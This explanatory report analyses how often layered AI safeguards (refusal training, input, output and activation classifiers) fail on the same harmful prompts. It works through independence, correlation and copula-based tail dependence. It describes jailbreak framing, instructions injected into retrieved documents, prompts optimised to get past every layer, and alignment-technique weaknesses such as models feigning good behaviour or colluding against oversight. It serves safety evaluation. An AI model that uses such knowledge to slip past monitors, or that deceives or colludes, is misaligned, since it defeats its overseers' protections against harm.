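# Tail Dependence Between AI Safeguards: Estimating How Often They Fail Together

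## What does it mean to assume that AI safeguards fail independently?

Companies that offer large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, put several safeguards around each model. For example, they may train the model to refuse dangerous requests and use a separate program to read each request and block harmful ones. Engineers call this defence in depth. The safeguards form the layers of a safeguard stack, and a harmful input succeeds only if every layer lets it through. The stack's safety therefore depends on how often all its layers fail on the same input. This is hard to observe because good layers seldom fail, so people often assume that the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failures are unrelated to another's. That assumption can be badly wrong if the safeguards have tail dependence, the statistical term for a tendency of rare extremes to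 occur together.

### One prompt, several layers

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a current set of safeguards against using a model for cyberattacks, which combines trained refusals, classifiers that monitor the whole system, and offline detection of abuse. OpenAI had already added activation classifiers, which analyze a model's internal numerical state rather than its words. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as safeguards.

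Suppose a user asks such a system for code that breaks into a hospital's network, framing the request as a scene for a novel. A rule-based filter finds no match in its list of forbidden patterns. An input classifier, usually a smaller model, gives the request a risk score just below its blocking threshold. The main model accepts the fictional framing and starts to answer, and the activation classifier's score also stays below its threshold. Finally, an output classifier checks the draft. If it blocks the draft, the user receives a refusal despite the four earlier failures. The attack succeeds only if the output classifier fails too, so that all five safeguards fail on the same prompt. Offline monitoring may lead the company to close the account later, but it cannot stop this answer, so it does not belong in a calculation about single prompts.

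A miss is a layer's failure to stop an input that it should stop, but researchers must still choose what counts as stopping. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested layers that check the actions of AI agents before the actions run. One layer, a language model acting as a judge, answered "review", which would pass the decision to a human, on 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Counting "review" as a miss instead of a catch reversed five of the study's conclusions.

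The remaining terms are shares of a stated set of harmful inputs. Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful prompts to an input classifier and an activation classifier, and each misses 100 of them. Each then has a miss rate of 10%. If 46 prompts get past both classifiers, the joint miss rate is 4.6%. The conditional miss rate, meaning the share of the input classifier's misses that the activation classifier also misses, is 46%. The classifiers fail independently if this conditional rate equals the activation classifier's overall miss rate. The activation classifier would then miss 10% of the 100 prompts that the input classifier missed, so about 10 prompts would get past both.

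### The multiplication rule

If all the layers fail independently, the joint miss rate is the product of their separate miss rates:

joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If safeguards fail independently, the probability that all of them miss a harmful action is the product of their individual miss rates. Yang describes this as the usual justification for stacking safeguards. A rule layer that misses 13.4% of harmful actions and a judge that misses 10.5% should together miss about 1.4%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail one time in ten billion if they were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together.

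The rule appears in recent work both as a formula and as an unstated premise. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, use it to model three attack detectors. At settings chosen for illustration, the first detector alone catches 61.6% of attacks and all three together catch 95.2%. They list independence as a limitation of the model, since an attacker who gets past network monitoring may also be well placed to get past the monitoring of individual machines. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed design for government chatbots, multiplies the failure rates of seven layers to get an attack success rate of 0.045%, then adds a sensitivity analysis for correlated failures. Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, don't calculate a combined rate, but they expect stacking defences to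 work because the defences' mistakes are "likely to be uncorrelated", a claim they don't support with measurements.

A more detailed calculation comes from Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, who work through the case of an insurance company's AI assistant. Their four layers are:

- the model's own training and instructions;
- classifiers on its input and output;
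- access controls in the surrounding application;
- a division of labour between two models, in which a model with no permissions reads untrusted documents and passes on only a structured summary.

When a user types an instruction meant to override the assistant's rules, it gets past the model 40% of the time, the input classifier 30% and the output filter 50%. If these safeguards fail independently, the instruction gets past all three 6.0% of the time, which is the product of the three rates. When the same kind of instruction is inside a document that the assistant retrieves, it succeeds 80% of the time against the model alone. Adding the input classifier lowers that only to 76%, adding the output filter lowers it to 42%, and adding the two-model arrangement lowers it to 4.2%. For some attacks, only one safeguard is effective. A request for records that the user has no right to see always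 gets past the model, the input classifier and the output filter, but access controls cut its success rate to 2%.

Darapaneni and colleagues state that these rates are assumptions. A simulation of 2,000 requests per type of attack matches the products to within 1.5 percentage points, which confirms the multiplication but doesn't test whether real layers are independent. They concede that multiplying the rates isn't valid for layers that share a model family or a blind spot in some language. They still consider it the right starting point because it shows which attacks only one control can stop.

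AI developers justify layering safeguards in more general terms. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* compares the practice with aerospace and nuclear power, and says the aim is that all the defences "would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes mechanisms that are each imperfect but together make the model very difficult to misuse. Neither document quantifies the combined protection or claims that the layers fail independently, and both arguments would hold even if failures were substantially correlated. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI goes a little further and calls its stack "more than the sum of its parts". Readers who multiply the layers' published miss rates are assuming independence, which the developers did not state.

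### Two layers with correlated misses

For two layers there is an exact replacement for the product. Let each layer's result on an input be 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The correlation between these two variables is called phi (φ). It is 0 when the layers are independent and 1 when they miss exactly the same inputs. By definition, φ is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds the product p₁p₂, divided by the standard deviations of the two variables, which are √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)). Rearranging gives the form that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use for stacks of AI safeguards:

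joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If φ = 0.4 and two layers each miss 10%, the product of their miss rates is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%. If each layer misses 1%, the joint miss rate is 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.0099, or about 0.41%.

| Miss rate of each layer | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate at φ = 0.4 | Ratio |
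|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4.6% | 4.6 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.41% | 41 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.040% | 401 |

The same correlation raises the joint miss rate above the independent estimate by a larger factor when failures are rarer. For two equally good layers, the share of attacks missed by one layer that the other also misses is p + φ(1−p), which falls only as far as φ as p approaches zero. An independent layer with a 1% miss rate would stop 99 of every 100 attacks that had got past its partner, but at φ = 0.4 it stops about 59. Cutting both layers' miss rates from 10% to 1% would reduce the joint miss rate a hundredfold if they were independent, but only about elevenfold at φ = 0.4. The table holds φ fixed from row to row, and only measurement can show whether φ stays constant in real safeguards as their misses become rarer.

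If φ were negative, the product would overestimate how often both layers miss, though the possible improvement is small. At miss rates of 10%, the lowest possible φ is about −0.11, which occurs when the two layers have no misses in common.

Values of φ from different pairs of layers are not directly comparable. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the miss rate of the stronger layer, so φ can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. For layers that miss 1% and 10%, the largest possible φ is about 0.30, and at that value the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses. The formula also assumes that both layers judge the same input. If one layer rewrites the prompt before it reaches the other, separate measurements of the two layers no longer describe the assembled system.

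An extra layer can still help when its failures are correlated with those of the first, but it helps less. Adding layer 2 to layer 1 lowers the miss rate by p₁ × (1 − conditional miss rate), which is positive whenever layer 2 catches anything that layer 1 lets through. In the 10% example, the correlated layer still cuts successful attacks from 100 per thousand to 46. The benefit depends on which inputs a layer catches, and its score on its own can be a poor guide to that. When Yang added a set of cloud-computing rules to the rule layer, that layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions by itself, caught two or three of the actions that each group of judges had missed.

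### False refusals combine the other way

A harmful prompt succeeds only if both layers miss it, but either layer alone can cause a false refusal by blocking or declining a harmless prompt. If the two layers wrongly block shares f₁ and f₂ of harmless prompts, the pair blocks f₁ + f₂ minus the share that both block.

Ideally, two safeguards would block the same harmless prompts but miss different harmful ones, because overlap in false refusals means fewer harmless prompts are blocked in total, while overlap in misses lets more harmful prompts through. Two layers that each block 5% of harmless prompts will together block 9.75% if they are independent, 7.85% if φ is 0.4, and 5% if they always block the same ones. The φ for false refusals must be measured separately, on harmless inputs, since a pair of layers may have a high φ on one kind of input and a low φ on the other.

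Each added layer can only raise the total false-alarm rate. The three detectors that Aljumaily and colleagues modelled each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless events, and together they do so on 14.3% if their errors are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this kind of arithmetic with a real stack of seven safeguards, using 100 harmless prompts. When tested one at a time, the safeguards refused 60 different prompts between them. The total would have been 81 if their refusals were independent, and 39, the number refused by the strictest safeguard, if they overlapped completely. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own, because two of the safeguards change the prompt or the instructions that the rest of the system processes.

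Developers knowingly accept some false positives. Anthropic set the classifiers for its Fable 5 model to block many requests that are probably harmless, with a wider "safety margin" than in any of its earlier launches. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks can stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. A wider margin lowers a layer's miss rate, but it does not by itself make the remaining misses more independent of other layers' misses.

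### Which inputs count

A safeguard's miss rate depends on the type of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. At one fixed setting, it stopped all 100 harmful prompts that contained a machine-generated string of odd characters, but none of the 100 harmful prompts that an automated search had padded with fluent sentences.

An average over several sources of test cases can hide similar differences. The rule layer in Yang's study missed 13.4% of harmful actions overall, but 52.9% of those in a collection from outside the domain its rules covered. That collection supplied 87 of the 560 harmful actions and about 46 of the rule layer's 75 misses. A different mix of sources would have changed the overall miss rate, even with the same safeguard and no attacker.

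The choice of inputs also affects φ. In the insurance example, the model misses 40% of typed instructions and 80% of those hidden in documents, while the input classifier misses 30% and 95%. The example assumes that the two layers fail independently within each type, so both miss 12% of typed instructions and 76% of hidden ones. If the inputs are split evenly between the two types, the overall miss rates are 60% for the model and 62.5% for the classifier. Multiplying these gives a joint miss rate of 37.5%, but the true rate is 44%, the average of 12% and 76%. The resulting φ of about 0.27 comes entirely from mixing the two types.

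Attackers make the problem harder because they choose their inputs after seeing what fails. Ordinary traffic is a rough sample of what users send, whereas an attacker searches for the prompts that every layer misses, however rare they are. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a classifier reading the model's internal state blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful prompts but none of the versions that their search had optimised against it. Repeated attempts help even an attacker who doesn't adapt. If each attempt were a fresh draw from the same set of prompts, a joint miss rate of 0.41% would give an attacker about an 87% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts, compared with 5% at the 0.01% rate predicted by multiplying the layers' individual miss rates.

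OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to defeat safeguards. The implied miss rate of 8.5% applies only to the model's trained refusals on those prompts. Multiplying it by a classifier's miss rate from a different set of prompts, or from prompts that testers tuned against the classifier alone, would not give the joint miss rate on any set of inputs.

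## Why do safeguards that were built separately fail on the same inputs?

Two safeguards can fail together even if they were built separately. This happened in N-version programming, in which several people write the same program from one specification and a voter takes the majority output. Airbus applied the idea to its A310, running two separately written programs to control the wing flaps. In the 1980s many software engineers assumed that such programs would fail independently, but an experiment published in 1986 showed that their failures could be far from independent.

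### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

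The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them, although the Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

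About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested several explanations, including that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get the same parts wrong. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had tested.

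The result set off a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of the method, and three former students attributed it to casual programming, inadequate testing and the small size of the problem. They cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which 82 faults were removed before acceptance and only one pair was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA papers reported no test of independence. A NASA-led team ran one on 20 programs written by a process close to UCLA's, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports that those failures were dependent too. This replication is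 better evidence than either side's views on the other's programmers, though all these experiments used students and fairly small programs.

Redundancy still greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Taking the majority of three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, though the rate would have been about 0.0001% if the versions had failed independently.

### Input difficulty

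*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why programs written independently may not fail independently. Its model covers all the versions of a program that programmers might write to one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those versions that fail on x. The probability p that a randomly chosen version fails on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ(x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs.

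Now suppose someone picks two versions independently. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The overall chance that both fail is the average of θ(x)² over the inputs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The term p² is the estimate that assumes independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, two versions chosen in this way fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their authors worked separately.

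For AI safeguards, the versions are all the safeguards that developers might build against the same harm, and θ(x) is the input's difficulty, meaning the probability that it gets past a safeguard picked at random from that set. Suppose 90% of harmful prompts have a difficulty of 0.01 and the other 10% have a difficulty of 0.5. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%. If two safeguards failed independently, their joint miss rate would be the square of that, or 0.35%. The true joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5%, which is about seven times the independent estimate. The corresponding φ is about 0.39.

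A prompt that one layer misses is likely to be hard, because in this example hard prompts cause 85% of each layer's misses despite being only a tenth of the total. A second layer that stops 94% of all prompts therefore stops only 57% of those the first layer missed. Making both layers perfect on the easy prompts would barely change the joint miss rate, since almost all joint misses are on hard prompts. An attacker who knew which prompts were hard and sent only those would get past both layers a quarter of the time.

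The formula gives an average over all the pairs of safeguards that developers might build, so a particular pair can do better or worse. Researchers cannot observe every possible safeguard, so they have to estimate input difficulty from the ones they can test. They can learn how much of the correlation difficulty explains only by testing assembled stacks.

### Safeguards built by different methods

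Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods. Methods A and B each have their own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. In Darapaneni and colleagues' insurance example, both the model and the input classifier did worse on instructions hidden in documents. The covariance there was 6.5 percentage points, which accounts for the whole gap between the true joint miss rate and the estimate from multiplying the two separate miss rates.

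If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two fail together less often than they would if they were independent. Suppose again that each layer misses half of a difficult tenth of the prompts and 1% of the rest, but that the two difficult tenths don't overlap. Each layer still misses 5.9% overall, but both miss only 0.11%, less than a third of the independent estimate.

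To achieve this, each safeguard must do better than its own average on the prompts that usually defeat the other. Using different techniques or coming from different companies is not enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed's text filter caught odd strings but not fluent padding, so it would pair well with a safeguard that has the opposite strengths. The advantage is also fragile, and attackers have every reason to look for prompts that are hard for both layers. If 2% of the prompts in the example were replaced by prompts with a difficulty of 0.5 for both layers, the joint miss rate would rise to about 0.6%, above the new independent estimate of 0.46%.

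### What AI safeguards have in common

Some prompts may be hard for any safeguard, perhaps because their harmful purpose is well hidden. Developers can make joint failures more likely still by building their safeguards from the same parts.

**Base models.** Developers often make a safeguard by further training an existing language model, called the base model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much sharing a base model leads to shared failures. They took 75 base models, three trained separately on each of 25 collections of text, and gave two copies of each the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. They then sampled 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 resulting models.

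| What the two models share, besides safety training | Correlation of failure rates across prompts | Chance that a prompt which reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same pretraining data, but separate training runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Two models with the same base were nearly interchangeable. But models with different bases and pretraining data still had a correlation of 0.779, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from the prompts or the shared safety training. These correlations compare failure rates, so they are not values of φ. For single attempts, φ would be lower because chance also affects whether each attempt succeeds. The models had at most a billion parameters, and all had the same job of refusing. A classifier and a chatbot built from the same base model might differ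 more.

Guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, often share a base model. Of the four public guards compared in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), two derive from Meta's Llama models. Alibaba built both Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard on its Qwen3 model, according to *TRACE* (2026). Using several copies of one model also adds little variety. In the forecasting experiments of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

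Developers train different guards on the same public collections of labelled prompts. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describe guards trained on the same three collections. One guard trained on the WildGuardMix collection scored 86.9 out of 100 on that collection's test but 55.3 on the test from another collection, ToxicChat. Two guards trained on the same collection could well fail on the same prompts.

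The evidence on general pretraining data is weaker. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, changing the pretraining data had much less effect than changing the training run. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggested overlapping data as one possible cause, but did not isolate its effect. Some events are harder to forecast than others for every model, which could also produce such correlations. Differences in difficulty might also help explain why *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more highly correlated errors, even after accounting for developer, architecture and size. As models make fewer idiosyncratic mistakes, more of their remaining errors may be on questions that are hard for all of them.

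A guard labels text according to a written policy on what counts as harmful. If two guards follow a policy that omits some kind of harm, both will let it through even if they apply the policy perfectly. Reliability engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for an event or weakness that disables several layers at once, and they have formulas for estimating how often this happens. Knight and Leveson's careful specification largely kept this cause out of their experiment, so their results may understate how often safeguards that share a flawed policy fail together.

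A grader is the person or program that decides whether a response was safe. If developers use one grader to label the training data for several safeguards, its mistakes can pass into all of them. A grader used only for testing does not cause safeguards to fail together, but its mistakes can make them appear to fail together. The automatic grader in Chang and colleagues' study often mistook refusals for compliance. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, which the researchers corrected to 27.8% after checking a sample by hand. Human labels for four of the models still showed that a shared base model made failures more similar.

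Some safeguards depend on the model they protect. If that model doesn't recognize a coded request as harmful, it may answer it, and an activation classifier that reads its internal state may also miss the harm. The four guards in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* avoid this dependence because they read only text, but they can still misread the same text in the same way.

### Is there a single scale of difficulty?

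If every safeguard ranked prompts from easy to hard in the same order, negative covariance would be impossible. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how close AI models come to sharing one ranking. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of answers. They treated the models as pupils, the harmful prompts as questions, and a safe refusal as the right answer.

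Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from five families at different randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, producing about 1.9 million responses. A single factor explained 73% of the variance in the results and was more than seven times as large as the next. Models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others too, so the researchers concluded that safety is mainly one-dimensional.

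The 73% figure depends on averaging ten answers to each prompt. With one answer, the main factor explained only 24%, because chance affects any single response. Chance also affects an attacker's single attempt, so the 73% overstates how predictable one joint failure would be. On a second set of prompts, tested with one answer each, the main factor was only 3.3 times as large as the next. The 61 configurations also contain far fewer than 61 separate models, and the study compared whole models instead of the layers of a safeguard stack. Even these models failed most in different languages, often Swahili or Javanese for GPT models and English for every Grok configuration.

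Studies with other tests found more than one dimension. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models on eight benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. However, its tests were broader and included truthfulness and the refusal of harmless requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used results from 81 models on a single benchmark of harmful requests. The researchers could predict the results much better by treating direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text as three separate scales.

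These studies suggest that some prompts are harder than others for most models, but that the type of request also matters. Safeguards could therefore have different weaknesses, but the studies do not show that those now in use do.

### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai looked for common weaknesses in a different set of protections: seven techniques for training or designing AI systems so that they do not cause harm. For each technique, Dung and Mai considered seven conditions under which it might fail, and argued from published research whether it was vulnerable:

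- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety.
- **Capability:** AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- **Deception:** a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat oversight.
- **Spread:** training on one narrow bad behaviour causes misbehaviour elsewhere.
- **Judging:** checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
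- **Generalization:** safety training has dangerous effects in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai judged the technique vulnerable.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Judging | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Training on AI ratings | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
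| Training a strong model with a weaker supervisor | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate between AIs before a human judge | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Editing a model's internal representations | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI, which predicts but does not pursue goals | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification, in which humans split tasks among AIs | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

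The three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods have almost the same weaknesses. Training on AI ratings and training with a weaker supervisor have the same listed weaknesses, and training on human ratings differs from them only on collusion. Debate and representation editing complement each other much better because generalization is the only listed weakness they share. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining these two.

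Some of the scores are debatable. Dung and Mai warn of both deception and collusion in their discussion of iterated amplification, but they mark the technique as safe from both in their table. They call their analysis exploratory and say that neither list is complete.

The table also contains no probabilities. A "yes" means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. Suppose a condition has a 10% chance of arising, and two techniques fail independently of each other once it does. If each fails half the time under that condition, both fail in 2.5% of all cases. If each fails 5% of the time, both fail in 0.025% of all cases. The two pairs would have identical rows in the table, although the first pair is a hundred times more likely to fail together.

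## What is tail dependence, and why can ordinary correlation miss it?

Tail dependence between two safeguards is the tendency of the few harmful prompts that get past one, even when it is strict, to get past the other too. Developers can often make a safeguard stricter by lowering the level of suspicion at which it blocks a prompt, but the benefit of doing this to both safeguards depends on their tail dependence. Ordinary correlation can miss this tendency because it summarizes how the safeguards rate all prompts, while joint misses come from the rare harmful ones that both rate as low in suspicion.

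### From suspicion scores to copulas

Many classifiers and probes give each prompt a suspicion score and miss a harmful prompt when its score falls below a threshold. Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful prompts to an input classifier that gives scores from 0 to 1. If 100 of them score below 0.3, the classifier has a miss rate of 10% at that threshold. An activation classifier with scores from −20 to 20 might have the same miss rate at a threshold of −4.

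Statisticians put both safeguards' scores on one scale by replacing each score with its rank, the share of harmful prompts that score no higher. A prompt with a rank of 0.03 is among the 3% that the safeguard scores as least harmful. A safeguard with a miss rate of 10% misses the prompts with ranks up to 0.1, whatever scale its scores use.

A copula is the joint distribution function of these ranks. Its value C(u, v) is the share of prompts that rank no higher than u on the first safeguard and no higher than v on the second. Setting u and v to the two miss rates gives the share that both safeguards miss:

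joint miss rate = C(p₁, p₂)

The mathematician Abe Sklar introduced the name in 1959. Sklar's theorem states that every joint distribution F of two scores has a copula that satisfies

F(s₁, s₂) = C(F₁(s₁), F₂(s₂))

where F₁ and F₂ are the distributions of the separate scores. If the scores are continuous, there is only one such copula. The theorem lets analysts study each safeguard by itself and then study the dependence between them as a separate problem. For independent safeguards the copula is C(u, v) = uv, which is the multiplication rule. If two safeguards rank all prompts in the same order, it is the smaller of u and v.

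### What correlation leaves out

The ordinary correlation between two scores depends on the scale used to report them. Suppose two classifiers report the logarithm of the odds that a prompt is harmful, and that these scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 and standard deviations of 2. Converting the scores to plain odds lowers the correlation to 0.12. The conversion doesn't change how each classifier ranks the prompts, so the classifiers still miss the same prompts at equivalent thresholds.

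Rank correlations avoid this problem. One of them, Kendall's tau, compares prompts two at a time. It is the share of pairs that both safeguards rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. But it still averages over all prompts. If each safeguard misses 1% of prompts, the joint misses make up at most 1% of prompts, so their number can change several-fold with little effect on tau.

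*Quantitative Risk Management* (Embrechts, Frey and colleagues, 2020) says it is a fallacy that the individual distributions of two variables and their correlation determine their joint distribution. It shows two samples from different copulas; in both, the variables are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.7. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 1999) traced such mistakes to a habit of assuming that all risks follow the normal distribution or a close relative, for which correlation is a natural measure of dependence.

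### The tail-dependence coefficient

Suppose both safeguards have the same miss rate p. The conditional miss rate is then C(p, p)/p. The lower tail-dependence coefficient λ is the limit of this rate as p approaches zero:

λ = lim C(p, p)/p as p → 0

If λ is positive, the joint miss rate is about λp when p is small. For example, if λ = 0.25, a second safeguard stops only about three-quarters of the harmful prompts that get past the first, even when both are very strict. Cutting both miss rates tenfold cuts the joint miss rate only about tenfold. If λ is zero, the joint miss rate shrinks faster than p, so the second safeguard stops a growing share of what the first misses as both become stricter.

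If two layers each have a miss rate of p, the probability that one misses given that the other has missed is p + φ(1 − p), so φ approaches λ as p approaches zero. Holding φ at 0.4 while the miss rates fall therefore amounts to assuming that λ is 0.4. If λ is zero, φ also approaches zero as the layers get stricter.

"Lower" refers to low suspicion scores. An upper coefficient describes how often two scores are both extremely high. Harmless prompts have their own copula, and its upper coefficient measures how much the safeguards' false refusals overlap when false refusals are rare.

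### Four copulas with the same rank correlation

**Gaussian.** This copula has the dependence of a joint normal distribution:

C(u, v) = Φ_ρ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v))

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a rank into the matching value of a standard normal variable, and Φ_ρ is the joint distribution function of two such variables with correlation ρ. In *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*, Sibuya (1960) showed that λ is zero whenever ρ is below 1. Banks later used this copula to price bundles of loans, with costly results.

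**Student t.** The t copula replaces the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which produces extreme values more often. It has a second parameter, the degrees of freedom ν. To draw a pair of scores, a computer generates two normal scores with correlation ρ and multiplies both by the same random factor. The factor is usually moderate but occasionally very large, and then both scores tend to be extreme. For safeguards, a comparable factor might be an unusual encoding that disrupts two classifiers at once. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives the coefficient as

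λ = 2T_{ν+1}(−√((ν+1)(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)))

where T_{ν+1} is the distribution function of a t variable with ν+1 degrees of freedom. At ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, the square root is about 1.29. A t variable with five degrees of freedom falls below −1.29 about 12.7% of the time, so λ is about 0.25. At the same correlation, λ is about 0.39 with two degrees of freedom and 0.08 with ten. As ν grows, the t copula approaches the Gaussian one and λ approaches zero. The t copula is in wide use in finance, according to *Clustering extremal dependence structures via Wasserstein distances between angular measures* (2026).

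**Clayton.** This copula has a simpler formula, with a parameter θ above zero:

C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

Setting both ranks to p in the Clayton copula and dividing by p gives (2 − p^θ)^(−1/θ), which approaches λ = 2^(−1/θ) as p approaches zero. It has tail dependence only at the lower end, so two safeguards that followed it would often overlook the same prompts but would agree less about which prompts are the most suspicious. The t copula has equal tail dependence at both ends.

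**Gumbel.** This copula has tail dependence only at the upper end. Its formula is

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ))

with θ at least 1. When both ranks are p, this equals p raised to the power 2^(1/θ), so the lower coefficient is zero. Two safeguards that followed it would agree most about the obviously harmful prompts and least about the innocent-looking ones.

Every copula in the table has a Kendall's tau of one-third, except the independent one, where tau is zero. A tau of one-third means the two safeguards rank two-thirds of all pairs of prompts in the same order. For the Gaussian and t copulas, this tau corresponds to ρ = 0.5.

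| Copula | Joint miss rate when each layer misses 10% | Each misses 1% | Each misses 0.1% | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% | 0.010% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| Gumbel, θ = 1.5 | 2.6% | 0.067% | 0.0017% | 0 |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.13% | 0.0054% | 0 |
| Student t, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 | 3.8% | 0.29% | 0.026% | 0.25 |
| Clayton, θ = 1 | 5.3% | 0.50% | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The Clayton copula gives about twice the joint miss rate of the Gumbel copula when each layer misses 10% of harmful prompts, and about 29 times the rate when each layer misses 0.1%. An analyst who knew both miss rates and the exact rank correlation still could not determine the joint miss rate to within a factor of ten.

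Developers may not be able to tell these copulas apart with ordinary tests. In a test with 1,000 harmful prompts and miss rates of 10%, the Gaussian copula predicts about 32 joint misses and the t copula about 38, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the developers then cut both miss rates to 0.1%, the joint miss rate under the t copula would be almost five times the rate under the Gaussian copula.

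Safeguards can have tail dependence even if their scores are uncorrelated. The t copula with ρ = 0 and four degrees of freedom has a λ of about 0.08. If two safeguards with this copula each missed 0.1% of harmful prompts, about 0.008% of harmful prompts would get past both, roughly 80 times the estimate from multiplying their miss rates. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* compares the normal and t distributions and concludes that there is no general relation between linear correlation and tail dependence.

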